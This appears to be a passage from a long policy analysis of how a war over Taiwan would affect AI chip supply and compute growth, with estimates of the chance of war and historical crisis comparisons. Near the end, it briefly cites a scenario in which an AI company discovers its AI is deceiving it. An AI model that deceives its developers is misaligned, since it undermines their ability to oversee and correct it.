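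Arms control could help if it reduced the number of AI projects that look threatening. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the Perry World House volume, think traditional treaties suit AI badly because military and civilian systems are often identical, and inspectors would have to see too many secrets. They propose a "cartel" of leading governments and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for instance by running it on distinct hardware. Companies would have a reason to join, since governments might pay more for approved systems and shut unapproved ones out of their markets. This could keep a rival from mistaking a commercial data centre for a weapons project. It would not reassure a rival if civilian AI made the other country's economy and research far stronger, because the rival would be right to expect a shift in power.

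American policy in late 2026 did not include the easiest measure, talking about AI in less threatening terms. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They find little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and warn that American talk of a race could persuade Beijing to start racing.

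## What would a war over Taiwan do to AI development?

A war over Taiwan could begin for reasons unrelated to AI and still change AI development more than any export control has. Sosis's forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* criticizes most AI forecasts for assuming that a US–China conflict would be about AI, or for leaving conflict out. The effect on AI development would depend mostly on how long Taiwan's chip exports stopped, and China could stop them without invading.

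### From inspections to invasion

In a quarantine, Chinese coast guard ships would inspect or turn back vessels bound for Taiwan as if they were enforcing customs law. In a blockade, China's armed forces would close the island's ports and airspace, which is an act of war. China could also seize islands that Taiwan governs near the Chinese coast, such as Kinmen and Matsu. An invasion would aim to take Taiwan itself, and the United States might fight to prevent it.

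| Form of conflict | Chip exports | Rough duration of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | Continue at first, then fall if fuel runs short | Weeks to months, probably partial |
| Seizure of outlying islands | No direct loss, since the islands have no advanced chip factories | Days to weeks, unless sanctions follow |
| Blockade | Stop almost completely | Length of the blockade, plus months to recover |
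| Invasion | Stop, and fighting probably wrecks factories | Years |
| War with the United States | As in an invasion, with Japanese and South Korean supplies also at risk | Years |

The durations are guesses, because no country has ever blockaded or invaded a leading chip producer.

Analysts cited by Fox News think China could rely on drills, inspections and restricted zones until insurers and shipping companies left the area. Finished chips mostly leave Taiwan by air, so losing sea traffic would first affect the chip factories' imports. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, depends on gas for much of its electricity, and stores only a couple of weeks' supply of liquefied gas. A quarantine that turned back gas tankers could shut the factories down while cargo planes were still flying.

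China might also increase its control over Taiwan gradually. The newsletter Doomberg describes a scenario by the analyst Freymann in which no single Chinese step justifies a war and no supply chain breaks at once, which leaves Washington to decide whether to escalate. AI companies might notice little for months. A partial precedent is August 2022, when China fired missiles into seven areas of sea around Taiwan after Nancy Pelosi's visit. Some experts saw this as a rehearsal for a blockade, according to TRENDS Research & Advisory's *Crisis in the Taiwan Strait* (2022), but chip exports continued.

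### Where AI chips come from

An AI chip needs a logic wafer to do the calculations, high-bandwidth memory, and advanced packaging to join them. TSMC makes the logic wafers and does the leading type of packaging, known as CoWoS, according to Epoch AI. Most of the memory comes from South Korea.

DW's *Taiwan's AI surge fuels global power, amid growing risks* (2026) reports that TSMC makes over 90% of the most advanced chips used in AI. Some of TSMC's factories are abroad, so the share made in Taiwan itself is more useful. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* puts that share at about 90% for advanced logic chips. Lower figures usually include older technology. I-Connect007's *U.S. to Hold Over 20% of Advanced Semiconductor Capacity by 2030* reports that the research firm TrendForce put Taiwan's share of advanced capacity at 71% in 2021. TrendForce expects it to fall to 58% by 2030, when the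 United States would have more than 20%.

TSMC's first Arizona factory reached high-volume production in late 2024, and the company planned two packaging plants there, Michigan Public (2025) reported. In July 2026 TSMC raised its planned American investment to $265 billion, for 12 factories and packaging plants, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). Most of these have not been built yet. Until packaging plants open nearby, Arizona's wafers must be packaged elsewhere, and TSMC has had to fly in thousands of Taiwanese workers to help run the site, as King's College London notes. A war could cut Arizona off from both the packaging and the workers.

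Samsung makes advanced logic chips in South Korea on a smaller scale, and TSMC plans to make more advanced chips in Japan than it first intended, Semafor reported. Both countries are close enough to Taiwan for a regional war to disrupt them. China aims to make 7- and 14-nanometre chips entirely with domestic equipment, while TSMC already makes 2-nanometre chips. According to King's College London, moving from 7 to 2 nanometres raises performance by 45% and cuts power use by 75%.

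None of these places has much spare capacity. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) found that chip production had become a binding limit on AI computing and that new factories take years to build.

### How far compute growth would fall

Analysts measure AI compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the processing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The following estimate, as of early December 2026, assumes that Taiwan's exports stop on 1 January 2027.

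- The world had 21.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, the figure in Cuofano (2026), in *The State of AI Compute*.
- The stock tripled in 2025, as Epoch AI estimates, so the world added about 14.2 million that year.
- Additions grow 2.5 times a year, the rate that Epoch AI finds since 2024. That gives 35.5 million in 2026 and 89 million in 2027, and a stock of about 57 million when the conflict starts.
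- Taiwan supplies 90% of new AI chips, and the existing ones keep working.

In the low-loss case, China blockades Taiwan for three months, exports recover to half their normal volume for the next three months, and the world loses about a quarter of the year's new chips. In the high-loss case, Taiwan exports nothing all year and factories elsewhere cannot get their chips packaged. Buyers receive only chips that had already left Taiwan, assumed to be 5% of the year's supply.

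| Case | New compute in 2027 | Stock at end of 2027 | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 89 million | 146 million | 156% |
| Low loss | 67 million | 123 million | 117% |
| High loss | 4 million | 61 million | 8% |

If factories outside Taiwan kept working and found packaging, they would add about 9 million to the high-loss case, and growth would be 23%. This would require continued shipments of memory chips from Korea.

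The starting stock is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put it at just over 15 million in January 2026. A different starting stock would change the totals but not the growth rates. The assumed pace of additions matters more. If additions only doubled in 2027, growth without a conflict would be 125%, and a conflict would reduce it by less.

The low-loss case sets the world back about two months. The effect of a long war is much harder to estimate. Sosis cites one report that says other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a far more pessimistic discussion that predicts about 15 years of microprocessor output at the level of the early 2000s. Losing 20 months of supply would leave the world with about 61 million H100-equivalents in September 2028 instead of roughly 270 million. Even that may be optimistic, since a company can match TSMC's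 technology long before it matches its production volume.

The economic damage would also reduce what companies could spend on chips. A war could cut GDP in the first year by 23% in South Korea, 14.7% in Japan, 11% in China, 10.9% in the European Union and 6.6% in the United States, according to an estimate published by Insurance Journal (2026). Share prices depend heavily on hopes for AI, and a crash would make it harder to finance data centres, so some of the missing 85 million units might not have found buyers anyway.

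### Who would gain?

Sosis is unsure whether the United States or China would come out ahead, and thinks it depends on how fast each expands its own chip production. The United States relies heavily on Taiwan, but would still have the factories in Arizona and whatever Intel could make. China would still have its own factories, which the United States could hardly shut down without bombing them, but would lose American chips, including much of its smuggled supply. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that smuggling provided about a third of China's compute up to 2025.

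The United States holds much more of the existing stock than China. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Of 57 million, that is about 41 million and 6 million, a gap of 35 million. The Institute for Progress's figure for China, 1.7 million by the end of 2026, would make the gap wider. Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, which is at most 1.4 million in the estimate above. Even if Huawei doubled its output every year and the United States received no new chips, China would not close the gap until 2030. Epoch AI expects Huawei to fall further behind Nvidia without foreign memory.

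The opposing argument is that a war could cut America's supply of new chips far more than China's. On these assumptions, the United States received roughly 25 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and would get about 3 million in 2027 in the high-loss case. Huawei's output might not fall at all, so the two countries would be adding compute at similar rates for the first time in years. A long war would therefore slowly erode the American advantage. Beijing may also have less to lose than it once did if Taiwan's factories stop, because export controls have already cut China off from many of their best chips, as Lawfare points out.

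Epoch AI's October 2026 work on a Taiwan shock supports the other side. It estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in chip supply. The method traces chips through whole economies, so the estimate probably applies better to phones and cars than to AI laboratories.

### Factories as a bargaining chip

China could gain much more from Taiwan's factories if they survived, but it might be unable to run them. Sosis doubts that TSMC's engineers, whose knowledge accounts for much of its advantage, would cooperate with an occupier. The factories also need foreign machines, spare parts and chemicals, which the Netherlands, Japan and the United States would probably withhold.

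A settlement could remove those obstacles. China might blockade Taiwan or take an outlying island, then offer to stop in return for looser export controls or access to technology from TSMC or ASML. If a deal gave China a fifth of the chips Taiwan would have supplied in 2027, China would receive about 16 million H100-equivalents, nearly three times its existing stock. A short blockade that ended in such a deal could therefore change the balance of computing power more than a war that destroyed Taiwan's chip industry.

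Sosis warns that American leaders who did not expect AGI soon might make this concession for little in return, or even see it as opening a market. Washington's approval of H200 sales makes that plausible. But a president who made such an offer under military pressure would face a Congress that was already trying to restrict chip sales in peacetime. Japan and the Netherlands would also have to agree to supply their equipment.

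### Data centres as targets

Iran's attacks on Amazon in 2026 are the first evidence of how commercial data centres fare in a war. On 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, drones directly hit two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, a data-centre certification body, called this the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud provider (Tom's Hardware, *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*).

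Amazon divides each region into zones with separate power and cooling, so customers can keep working if one fails. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE region, and banks and payment companies reported disruptions. FOX LA's *Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers expose cloud industry’s vulnerability* points out that ordinary security was little help, since fences and guards are meant to stop intruders rather than missiles.

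Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked the Bahrain site because Amazon hosted US military work there. Amazon declined to comment. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that the Guard published a list of 18 possible corporate targets, including G42, in late March, and that a second Bahrain site was damaged in April. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports that Iran claimed in July to have destroyed Amazon's main hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, but this is one side's account.

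Amazon could not restore the UAE data, and its whole Bahrain region was still effectively offline in September, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). But investors mostly stayed. EnterpriseAM found no broad halt to more than $100 billion of AI construction in the Gulf, although insurance costs had risen sharply and the UAE was considering spreading its planned Abu Dhabi campus over several sites. OpenAI, the campus's intended first tenant, had still not signed a lease by mid-September, according to *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026), carried by MSN.

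Amazon could order new chips after Iran's strikes, but in the high-loss case of a Taiwan war, nobody could replace a destroyed data centre's chips for years. Iran also hit American property in small neighbouring countries, whereas most American compute is on American soil, where a Chinese missile strike would risk nuclear war. American-owned sites in Japan or South-east Asia would be more exposed. Hackers would be a greater threat to sites in the United States, and might use the access that Volt Typhoon has already gained to power and water systems. American weapons could reach China's data centres, but Sosis does not know whether the United States could bomb the mainland without starting a nuclear war.

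Energy is a smaller problem for AI than chips. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz during the Iran war disrupted 20% of the world's liquefied gas supply and raised gas prices in Europe and Asia by about 70%. Epoch AI still judged in April that even a long conflict there would probably not harm the expansion of compute much. Data centres can use other fuels or move to other countries, but no other company can yet replace TSMC.

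### Who would control the remaining compute?

If few new chips arrived, governments would have to decide who could use the existing ones. In the United States this would be fairly simple, because five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The Defense Production Act of 1950 already allows the president to put military orders ahead of civilian ones. The government went further in 1942, when it stopped civilian car production so that factories could make weapons.

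Armed forces would want AI to search satellite images, find software flaws and guide drones. Most of this work involves running models rather than training new ones, and small onboard chips can guide a drone. Military demand could therefore speed up the development of some weapons while taking compute away from AI research.

Leaders might also see AGI as a way to win. In that case, Sosis expects secret state projects, assassinations, attacks on chip factories and data centres, and little room for safety research. Sosis admits that the post's thoughts on war are mostly speculation, but the worry about safety is reasonable, because a government that thought it was losing would have a strong reason to use a model before anyone had finished testing it.

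Official cooperation on safety would probably stop as well. Beijing suspended naval talks over Pelosi's visit, a much smaller matter than a war. The AI incident channel would be most useful in a war, but Beijing might close it for that reason, to keep the threat of escalation credible. Unofficial contacts might last longer. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have sponsored a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, which has covered targets that AI should never attack and human oversight of weapons.

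### Slower overall, perhaps faster for one laboratory

A long war would almost certainly slow AI development as a whole, though it would not stop it. Suppose better algorithms triple what developers can do with the same chips each year. Together with new chips, effective compute would grow 7.7-fold in a year of peace and 3.2-fold in a year of the high-loss case. The real slowdown would probably be greater, because researchers need compute to find better algorithms.

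A single project could still go faster. If a government raised one laboratory's share of the world's compute from 5% to 20%, the laboratory would have four times as much within months, a larger increase than a year of peacetime growth would bring. The government could do this only once, and it would have to take the chips from hospitals, businesses and other researchers. After that, the laboratory would face the same shortage as everyone else, unless the government also controlled the first new factories.

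Small companies and countries without their own data centres would lose access to computing power first, because the owners of scarce chips would serve their own governments and best customers. New chip factories would be built far from China, as some already are. After a short blockade, this shift might be the main lasting effect on AI, unless Washington had given up its chip controls to end the blockade.

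## How likely is a war over Taiwan, and how should that weight AI scenarios?

The weight a scenario deserves depends on both its likelihood and the damage it describes. A long war over Taiwan would almost certainly slow AI, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely one is. Forecasters, gamblers, foreign policy experts and intelligence officials have all given estimates, but they were mostly answering different questions.

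### The newest estimates

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, hosts the question *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022). Each year listed seems to mean before 1 January of that year, because the 2025 part resolved "no" on 1 January 2025. Other Metaculus questions cover a full-scale blockade and Chinese control of half the island.

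Polymarket and Manifold are betting markets. Polymarket's traders use a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar, while Manifold's use play money. If a share that pays $1 when an event happens costs 15 cents, the price implies a chance of about 15%. Asianet Newsable's *A New Crypto Wallet Is Wagering Big On A China–Taiwan Conflict* (2026) gives Polymarket's odds for January 2026, and TradingPedia's *Crude Falls as Iran Peace Hopes Grow, Taiwan in Focus* (2026) gives those for June. Manifold's market *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* settles according to Metaculus's decision.

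Three American think tanks have surveyed experts on the risk of conflict over Taiwan. The Council on Foreign Relations asks American specialists to rate possible conflicts each year for its *Preventive Priorities Survey*, and Focus Taiwan (2025) reported the rating for 2025. In late 2024, the Atlantic Council asked about 350 strategists whether China would try to take Taiwan by force within ten years. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) asked experts whether an invasion was possible.

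The latest official American view comes from a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026), based on four unnamed people, two of them serving officials.

| Question | Period | Who answered | Date | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-scale invasion (Metaculus) | Before 2028 | 886 forecasters | 18 November 2025 | 10% |
| Full-scale invasion (Metaculus) | Before 2030; before 2035 | Forecasters on the same question | 4 July 2025 | 30%; 41% |
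| Full-scale blockade (Metaculus) | Before 2030; before 2035 | 90 forecasters | 18 November 2025 | 40%; 70% |
| China controls at least half of Taiwan (Metaculus) | Before 2030 | 59 forecasters | 18 November 2025 | 13% |
| Invasion (Polymarket, in Asianet Newsable) | By end of 2026 | Traders | January 2026 | 13% |
| Invasion (Polymarket, in TradingPedia) | By end of 2027 | Traders | 16 June 2026 | 15.5% |
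| Full-scale invasion (Manifold) | Before 2030 | Play-money traders | 9 May 2026 | 32% |
| Severe cross-strait crisis (Council on Foreign Relations, in Focus Taiwan) | During 2025 | 680 responses | November 2024 | "Moderate" likelihood |
| China tries to take Taiwan by force (Atlantic Council) | Ten years | About 350 strategists | Late 2024 | 65% agreed |
| Invasion is possible (CSIS) | Ten years | Experts | Before 2025 | 63% agreed |
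| Invasion (The Straits Times) | Before 2028 | Four people who know US thinking | 1 October 2026 | "Increasingly unlikely" |

### How the estimates moved in 2025 and 2026

Metaculus put the chance of an invasion of Taiwan before 2028 at 20% in July 2025 and 10% in November. If forecasters had only adjusted for the shorter time left, the November figure would have been about 17%, so most of the drop came from lower estimates of the monthly risk.

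American officials' assessments shifted the same way a little later. In late 2025 the Pentagon said China was preparing to be able to win a fight for Taiwan by 2027, according to GDN Online. In March 2026 the US intelligence agencies judged that China's leaders had no current plan to invade in 2027 and no fixed timeline. By October, The Straits Times reported, officials thought an invasion before 2028 was increasingly unlikely because President Xi's anti-corruption campaign had set back the armed forces and Beijing wanted to see whether Taiwan's 2028 election would bring in a friendlier government.

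The same officials expect the danger to rise afterwards if the ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which stresses Taiwan's separate identity, wins a fourth term. One of them said 2028 would then become "pretty sporty". In the local elections of 28 November 2026, the DPP made large gains but did not unseat mayors from the main opposition party, the Kuomintang, in key cities (Ha 2026, *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026*). These results are only weak early evidence of the DPP's chances of a fourth term, because voters choose mayors for local reasons.

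That month, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, gave a more worried official view. It called the next 24 months a key window and saw a growing risk that China would quarantine or blockade the island, according to UDN's *九合一選舉前美國報告示警 兩岸關係進入關鍵24個月* (2026). The commission expects Xi to have a stronger military by 2028 but less confidence that political and economic pressure will work. This is compatible with what the officials told Reuters, because the window includes the 2028 election and the commission is mostly warning about measures short of invasion.

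The Washington Times (2026) quoted China experts who called the intelligence agencies' March judgment faulty and thought it too relaxed. The military purges are also hard to interpret. Hõbepappel (2026), in *Where There Is No Will*, a brief for an Estonian research centre, points out that China's top military body has shrunk to two men, Xi and the head of its anti-corruption agency, and considers an attack unlikely under such leadership. But the brief also suggests that Xi may have dismissed his top general, Zhang Youxia, because Zhang thought an early attack could not work and preferred to be ready by 2035. In either case, new commanders need time to learn their jobs, which lowers the risk in 2027. If Xi did dismiss Zhang for that reason, fewer people would be left to talk him out of a war later.

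### Why the answers differ

The largest differences between forecasts come from how they define a war. Struct's *Will China invade Taiwan by end of 2026?* reports that Polymarket counts any offensive to control inhabited territory that Taiwan governs, so a landing on Kinmen would qualify. Metaculus requires China to send at least 1,000 troops to bring the main island under Beijing's rule. A year-long blockade might not count under either rule, although it would do far more harm to AI than the loss of Kinmen.

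The public version of the March intelligence judgment has a similar gap because it deals only with invasion, as the Prospect Foundation, a Taiwanese think tank, objects. The agencies can be right that Chinese officials see a high risk of failure in an amphibious landing even if a blockade is becoming more likely. Metaculus forecasters seem to share this view, since they gave a blockade before 2030 a 40% chance. CSIS's experts seem to share it too, since only 27% of the Americans among them believed China could succeed in an amphibious invasion.

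Surveys often measure agreement rather than probability. The Atlantic Council's 65% means about two-thirds of its respondents expected an attempt within ten years, up from 50% a year earlier. If those respondents each put the chance at 60% and the rest put it at 20%, the average would be 46%. The CSIS figure is even less informative, because a person can call an event possible while giving it a 2% chance.

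Ratings expressed in words can also be misread. Focus Taiwan described the Council on Foreign Relations rating as a moderate likelihood of "war", but the experts were rating a severe crisis that would involve the United States. The council's 2026 edition defines "moderate" as an even chance. Taiwan received that rating every year from 2021 to 2025, yet only China's missile launches of August 2022 come close to such a crisis. If "moderate" meant an even chance each year, the probability of at most one crisis would be about 19%. That isn't low enough to prove the experts wrong, but it suggests they tended to overestimate the risk.

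Market prices tend to overstate the chance of an invasion, because a bet ties up money until the deadline. In June 2026, a "no" share in Polymarket's 2027 contract cost 84.5 cents, which implies a 15.5% chance of invasion. A trader who put the chance at 10% would expect to get 90 cents back, a gain of 4.2% a year. A safe savings account might pay about as much, so the trader would have little reason to bet against the market price. Some people may also buy "yes" shares as insurance, which would raise the price further.

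Small markets are easier for one person to move. The 2027 contract had attracted less than $1 million in total trades by June. The contract for the end of 2026 is much larger, at over $25 million, but in January one account held more than 790,000 of its "yes" shares. Manifold uses play money, so its traders have less to lose from a careless guess.

### From a yearly chance to a scenario's weight

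Converting each estimate to a yearly chance of war, *h*, lets us compare estimates that cover different periods. The chance of getting through one year without a war is 1 − *h*, so the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *h*)^*n*, and the chance that a war starts in that time is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*. For example, a yearly chance of 3% gives 1 − 0.97^5, or 14.1%, over five years.

Metaculus's 10% converts to about 5% a year using the same formula in reverse. The prices on Polymarket in June and Manifold in May both imply about 10% a year, and the Metaculus blockade figures imply about 12%.

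The historical record implies a lower figure. China last made a major attack on territory governed by Taiwan in 1958, when it shelled Kinmen. Laplace's rule of succession adds two imaginary years to the record, one with an attack and one without. After 68 years without such an attack, it gives a chance of 1 in 70, or 1.4% a year. That is probably too low, because China's navy is now far stronger. This section uses a 3% yearly chance of invasion, between the historical figure and Metaculus's, as an illustration rather than an estimate.

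Suppose that advanced AI, meaning whatever level of AI a scenario turns on, would arrive in 2, 4 or 9 years, with weights of 30%, 40% and 30%. These times and weights are also illustrative. If the chance of war is 3% a year, the chance that war comes before advanced AI is 5.9% in the first case, 11.5% in the second and 24.0% in the third. The weighted average is 13.6%. The table varies both the annual chance of war and the AI timeline.

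| Yearly chance of war | AI sooner (60%, 30%, 10%) | Starting case (30%, 40%, 30%) | AI later (10%, 30%, 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.2% | 4.8% | 6.6% |
| 3% | 9.4% | 13.6% | 18.4% |
| 5% | 15.1% | 21.4% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 27.8% | 37.8% | 49.0% |

Over these ranges, the yearly chance of war matters more than the date of AI. Raising that chance from 1% to 5% more than quadruples the answer in the starting case, while moving from the early AI dates to the late ones only doubles it.

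A constant yearly chance of war is a simplification, and the officials quoted by The Straits Times don't expect one. If the chance were 1% in 2027 and 5% in each later year, war would come first with a probability of about 18%.

The definition of war can change the result even more. For AI, the most important events are those that stop Taiwan's chip exports, and a blockade would do that. Metaculus forecasts imply a 12% chance of a blockade each year, which gives a 43% chance that one starts before advanced AI arrives. That is probably too high to plan on, since it comes from only 90 forecasters and a short blockade would delay AI developers by a few months rather than years. But it is a good reason not to treat an invasion estimate as covering every kind of conflict.

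In the starting case, a set of scenarios should give about one-seventh of its weight to futures in which war comes first. These futures belong in a separate branch, because averaging them into the main forecast would hide the effect of war. A 3% chance of the high-loss case described earlier, in which compute grows by 8% in 2027, lowers expected growth for that year only from 156% to about 152%. No company would change its plans over that difference, but many would fail if compute grew by only 8%.

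### What if AI and war affect each other?

The calculation wrongly treats the arrival of AI and the start of a war as independent. A Chinese government that saw the United States about to gain a decisive lead might be more willing to fight. If the yearly chance of war is 3% until the last year before advanced AI arrives, and 10% in that year, the chance that war comes first rises from 13.6% to about 20%.

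AI progress could also make war less likely. Leaders in Beijing who expected large gains from AI might not want to risk the factories that supply it, and American advances might convince them that an invasion would fail. If the chance fell to 1% in that last year, the result would be about 12%. The upward change is bigger because a small risk has more room to grow than to shrink, so planners who are uncertain about the link should raise their estimates somewhat.

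Other causes could affect both events. Worse relations between Washington and Beijing might speed up AI spending and raise the risk of war, which would make the two events likely to occur close together. Wars elsewhere might also tempt Beijing by overstretching the United States. *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, a forum post, imagines a war over Taiwan joining those in Ukraine and Iran, and notes that the United States moved missile defences from South Korea to the Gulf. But the officials told Reuters that China had learned from those wars to avoid a long fight, and that its forces are not yet ready for a quick one.

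War also delays AI. The delay changes when AI arrives but not the chance that war comes first, because the war has already begun by then. Without war, the starting case gives a 70% chance of advanced AI within four years. If war delays AI by three years, a 3% yearly chance of war lowers this to 64%, and a 10% yearly chance lowers it to 51%.

### Do AI timelines allow for war?

A forecast of AI's arrival may assume no major war or cover all possibilities, including war. These two kinds of forecast should give different dates, and readers can easily mistake one for the other. Forecasts that extrapolate from past trends in compute normally assume no major war, because those trends come from years in which Taiwan's chip factories kept working.

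In *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, Sosis found that the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, did not mention a conflict even in the forecasts it calls "all-things-considered". In *AI 2027*, Beijing considers attacking Taiwan only in response to America's lead in compute. In another scenario that Sosis cites, China does not impose a blockade until 2034, in response to American cyberattacks on Chinese AI. Sosis accepts that a model may leave out such shocks but wants forecasters to disclose the omission and estimate how likely the shocks are.

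The post covers few forecasts in detail, so the omission may be less common than it suggests. A forecaster can also allow for war in a final judgment without writing it down, but readers cannot then correct for that allowance.

How much the omission matters depends on when advanced AI is expected. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, objected in the comments that Sosis had made his group's timelines look later than they were. Sosis had relied mostly on a new model. With the settings of Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland, it puts AI that can replace human programmers in 2031 and superintelligence in 2034. Sosis conceded that a median in the early 2030s implies a 50% chance of earlier arrival, and that anyone confident of a takeoff before 2030 should give the argument less weight.

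In the starting case, allowing for a 3% annual chance of war lowers the chance of advanced AI within two years only from 30% to 28%. The reduction is larger for later dates. According to one commenter on the post, Kokotajlo and Lifland both put the chance that AI can replace programmers by January 2029 below 40%. If so, most of the probability in both forecasts falls in the years when American officials expect the risk over Taiwan to be higher.

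Leaving out war also excludes some outcomes entirely. A commenter on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* wants *AI 2027*'s compute forecast to include a case where the loss of Taiwan's chip supply leaves China with about as much compute as the United States. That is unlikely soon because the United States has a much larger stock of chips, but the commenter is worried about safety. In *AI 2027*, the leading American company has enough of a lead to slow down when it finds that its AI is deceiving it, and a war that shortened that lead could take away that option.

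A more useful forecast would give the chance of AI by a certain date if there is no war, the chance of a war before then, and the likely delay to AI if one happens. Readers who disagree about the chance of war could then change that number without rejecting the rest.

### Should anyone put a number on it?

There are good reasons to refuse to put a probability on a war over Taiwan. China has never tried to invade Taiwan's main island, so there is no record of similar cases to count. The decision may rest with one man, whose intentions could change after an election or an illness. A single forecast is also almost impossible to prove wrong. If 2026 ends without an invasion, Polymarket's 13% estimate from January could still have been reasonable.

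Liu (2026), in *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war*, adds that predictions can do harm. Western governments have planned around 2027 for years, and Liu argues that such countdowns shape budgets and military postures. The date probably came from Xi's order that his forces be able to take Taiwan by then, which is not a decision to attack.

Liu's main evidence for a low risk of war is investment in Fujian, the Chinese province opposite Taiwan. Governments and private investors are building railways, industrial parks and a large airport three kilometres from Kinmen, which seems a strange use of money if they expect a war there. Liu admits that this does not rule out a war. Russia finished Nord Stream 2, a costly gas pipeline to Germany, five months before it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

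Sceptics cannot avoid relying on probabilities, even if they leave them unstated. A company that builds its next data centre on the assumption that chips will keep arriving is acting as if the risk were small. Liu's claim that observers have overstated the likelihood of war is also a claim about probability, and would be easier to test if Liu gave a number. Describing the risk in words is no safer, as the confusion over "moderate" shows. Liu is right about dates, however. A yearly probability is better than a countdown because it does not single out a year, and forecasters can revise it when new signs appear.

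A range of probabilities reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure, and is often enough to make a decision. Suppose a data-centre company could spend $10 million a year on keeping spare chips. At a 1% yearly chance of war, the spares are worth buying if they would prevent a loss of more than $1 billion. At 5%, the threshold falls to $200 million. A company that expects the spares to prevent a $2 billion loss in a war should buy them at either probability, and one that expects them to prevent a $50 million loss should not. Only companies between the two thresholds need to know whether the chance is nearer 1% or 5%.

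## Which crises move rivals from one state to another?

Relations between rivals often change within weeks, during or just after a crisis. A constant yearly risk of war is easy to calculate with but misses these sudden changes. A trigger is an event that helps move rivals from one state to another, such as from an open race to managed rivalry. Similar events have led to a truce in one case and a war in another, so the conditions around a trigger matter as much as the trigger.

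### What a crisis changes

In a crisis, leaders learn how much a dispute hurts them. Suppose each side in a trade fight would gain 10 if the other gave in, and loses 1 for every week it holds out. Holding out another week is worthwhile if the other side has more than a 10% chance of giving in during that week. If the weekly loss rises to 3, that chance must exceed 30%. A shock that hurts both sides more than they expected therefore pushes both towards a deal, unless one thinks the other is about to give in.

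Crises also change who has influence at home, which can divide a government. Farmers and manufacturers gain influence when they lose sales, and security officials gain it after an attack. According to The Straits Times, officials in Beijing blamed the latest chip curbs in November 2026 on divisions within the Trump administration, which gave them a reason to stay close to the president. American senators also disagreed about AI talks. Semafor quoted the Republican James Lankford in favour of dialogue and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, who feared that it would lead to theft of American technology.

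A crisis can lead rivals to open a communication channel because their leaders find that they need to talk, or to close one because refusing to talk is an easy way to punish the other side.

### Cuba, the hotline and the test ban

In October 1962, American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy announced a naval blockade on 22 October, and for six days both governments had to act on old information. A long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took about half a day to reach the White House. By the time Kennedy's advisers had considered it, Khrushchev had broadcast a tougher one on Moscow radio. The Soviet ambassador in Washington later recalled handing urgent telegrams to a Western Union messenger on a bicycle. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly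 promised to remove American missiles from Turkey.

The United States had proposed faster communications at the Geneva disarmament conference in April 1962, but Washington and Moscow treated the matter as urgent only after the Cuban missile crisis. They signed a hotline agreement on 20 June 1963, and a teletype link between the two capitals opened on 30 August. Neither side gave up any weapons for it, and operators could test the link by exchanging messages every hour.

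The test ban took more work because talks, which began in 1958, had stalled over inspections. The United States wanted seven a year on Soviet territory, and Khrushchev would accept no more than three. In June 1963 Kennedy announced new talks and said the United States would not be the first to resume testing in the atmosphere. The negotiators avoided the dispute by leaving out underground tests, the only kind that required inspectors. In August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

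The Cuban missile crisis moved the United States and the Soviet Union from confrontation to managed rivalry, but it did not end the arms race. Soviet leaders had backed down partly because they had far fewer long-range missiles, and they spent the rest of the decade catching up.

### October 2025: rare earths and the Busan truce

The trade crisis of October 2025 ended in a truce three weeks after the first Chinese announcement. On 29 September the US Commerce Department had extended its sanctions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. On 9 October China's commerce ministry answered with new controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, motors and chip-making machines. From 1 December, foreign companies would need its permission to export products in which certain Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the value. The ministry would decide case by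 case whether to allow exports of materials for advanced chips and for AI with possible military uses.

The next day Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff from 1 November and controls on exports of "critical software". He also said he saw no reason to meet Xi later that month. American share prices had their worst day since April. Two days later Trump wrote that things with China would be fine.

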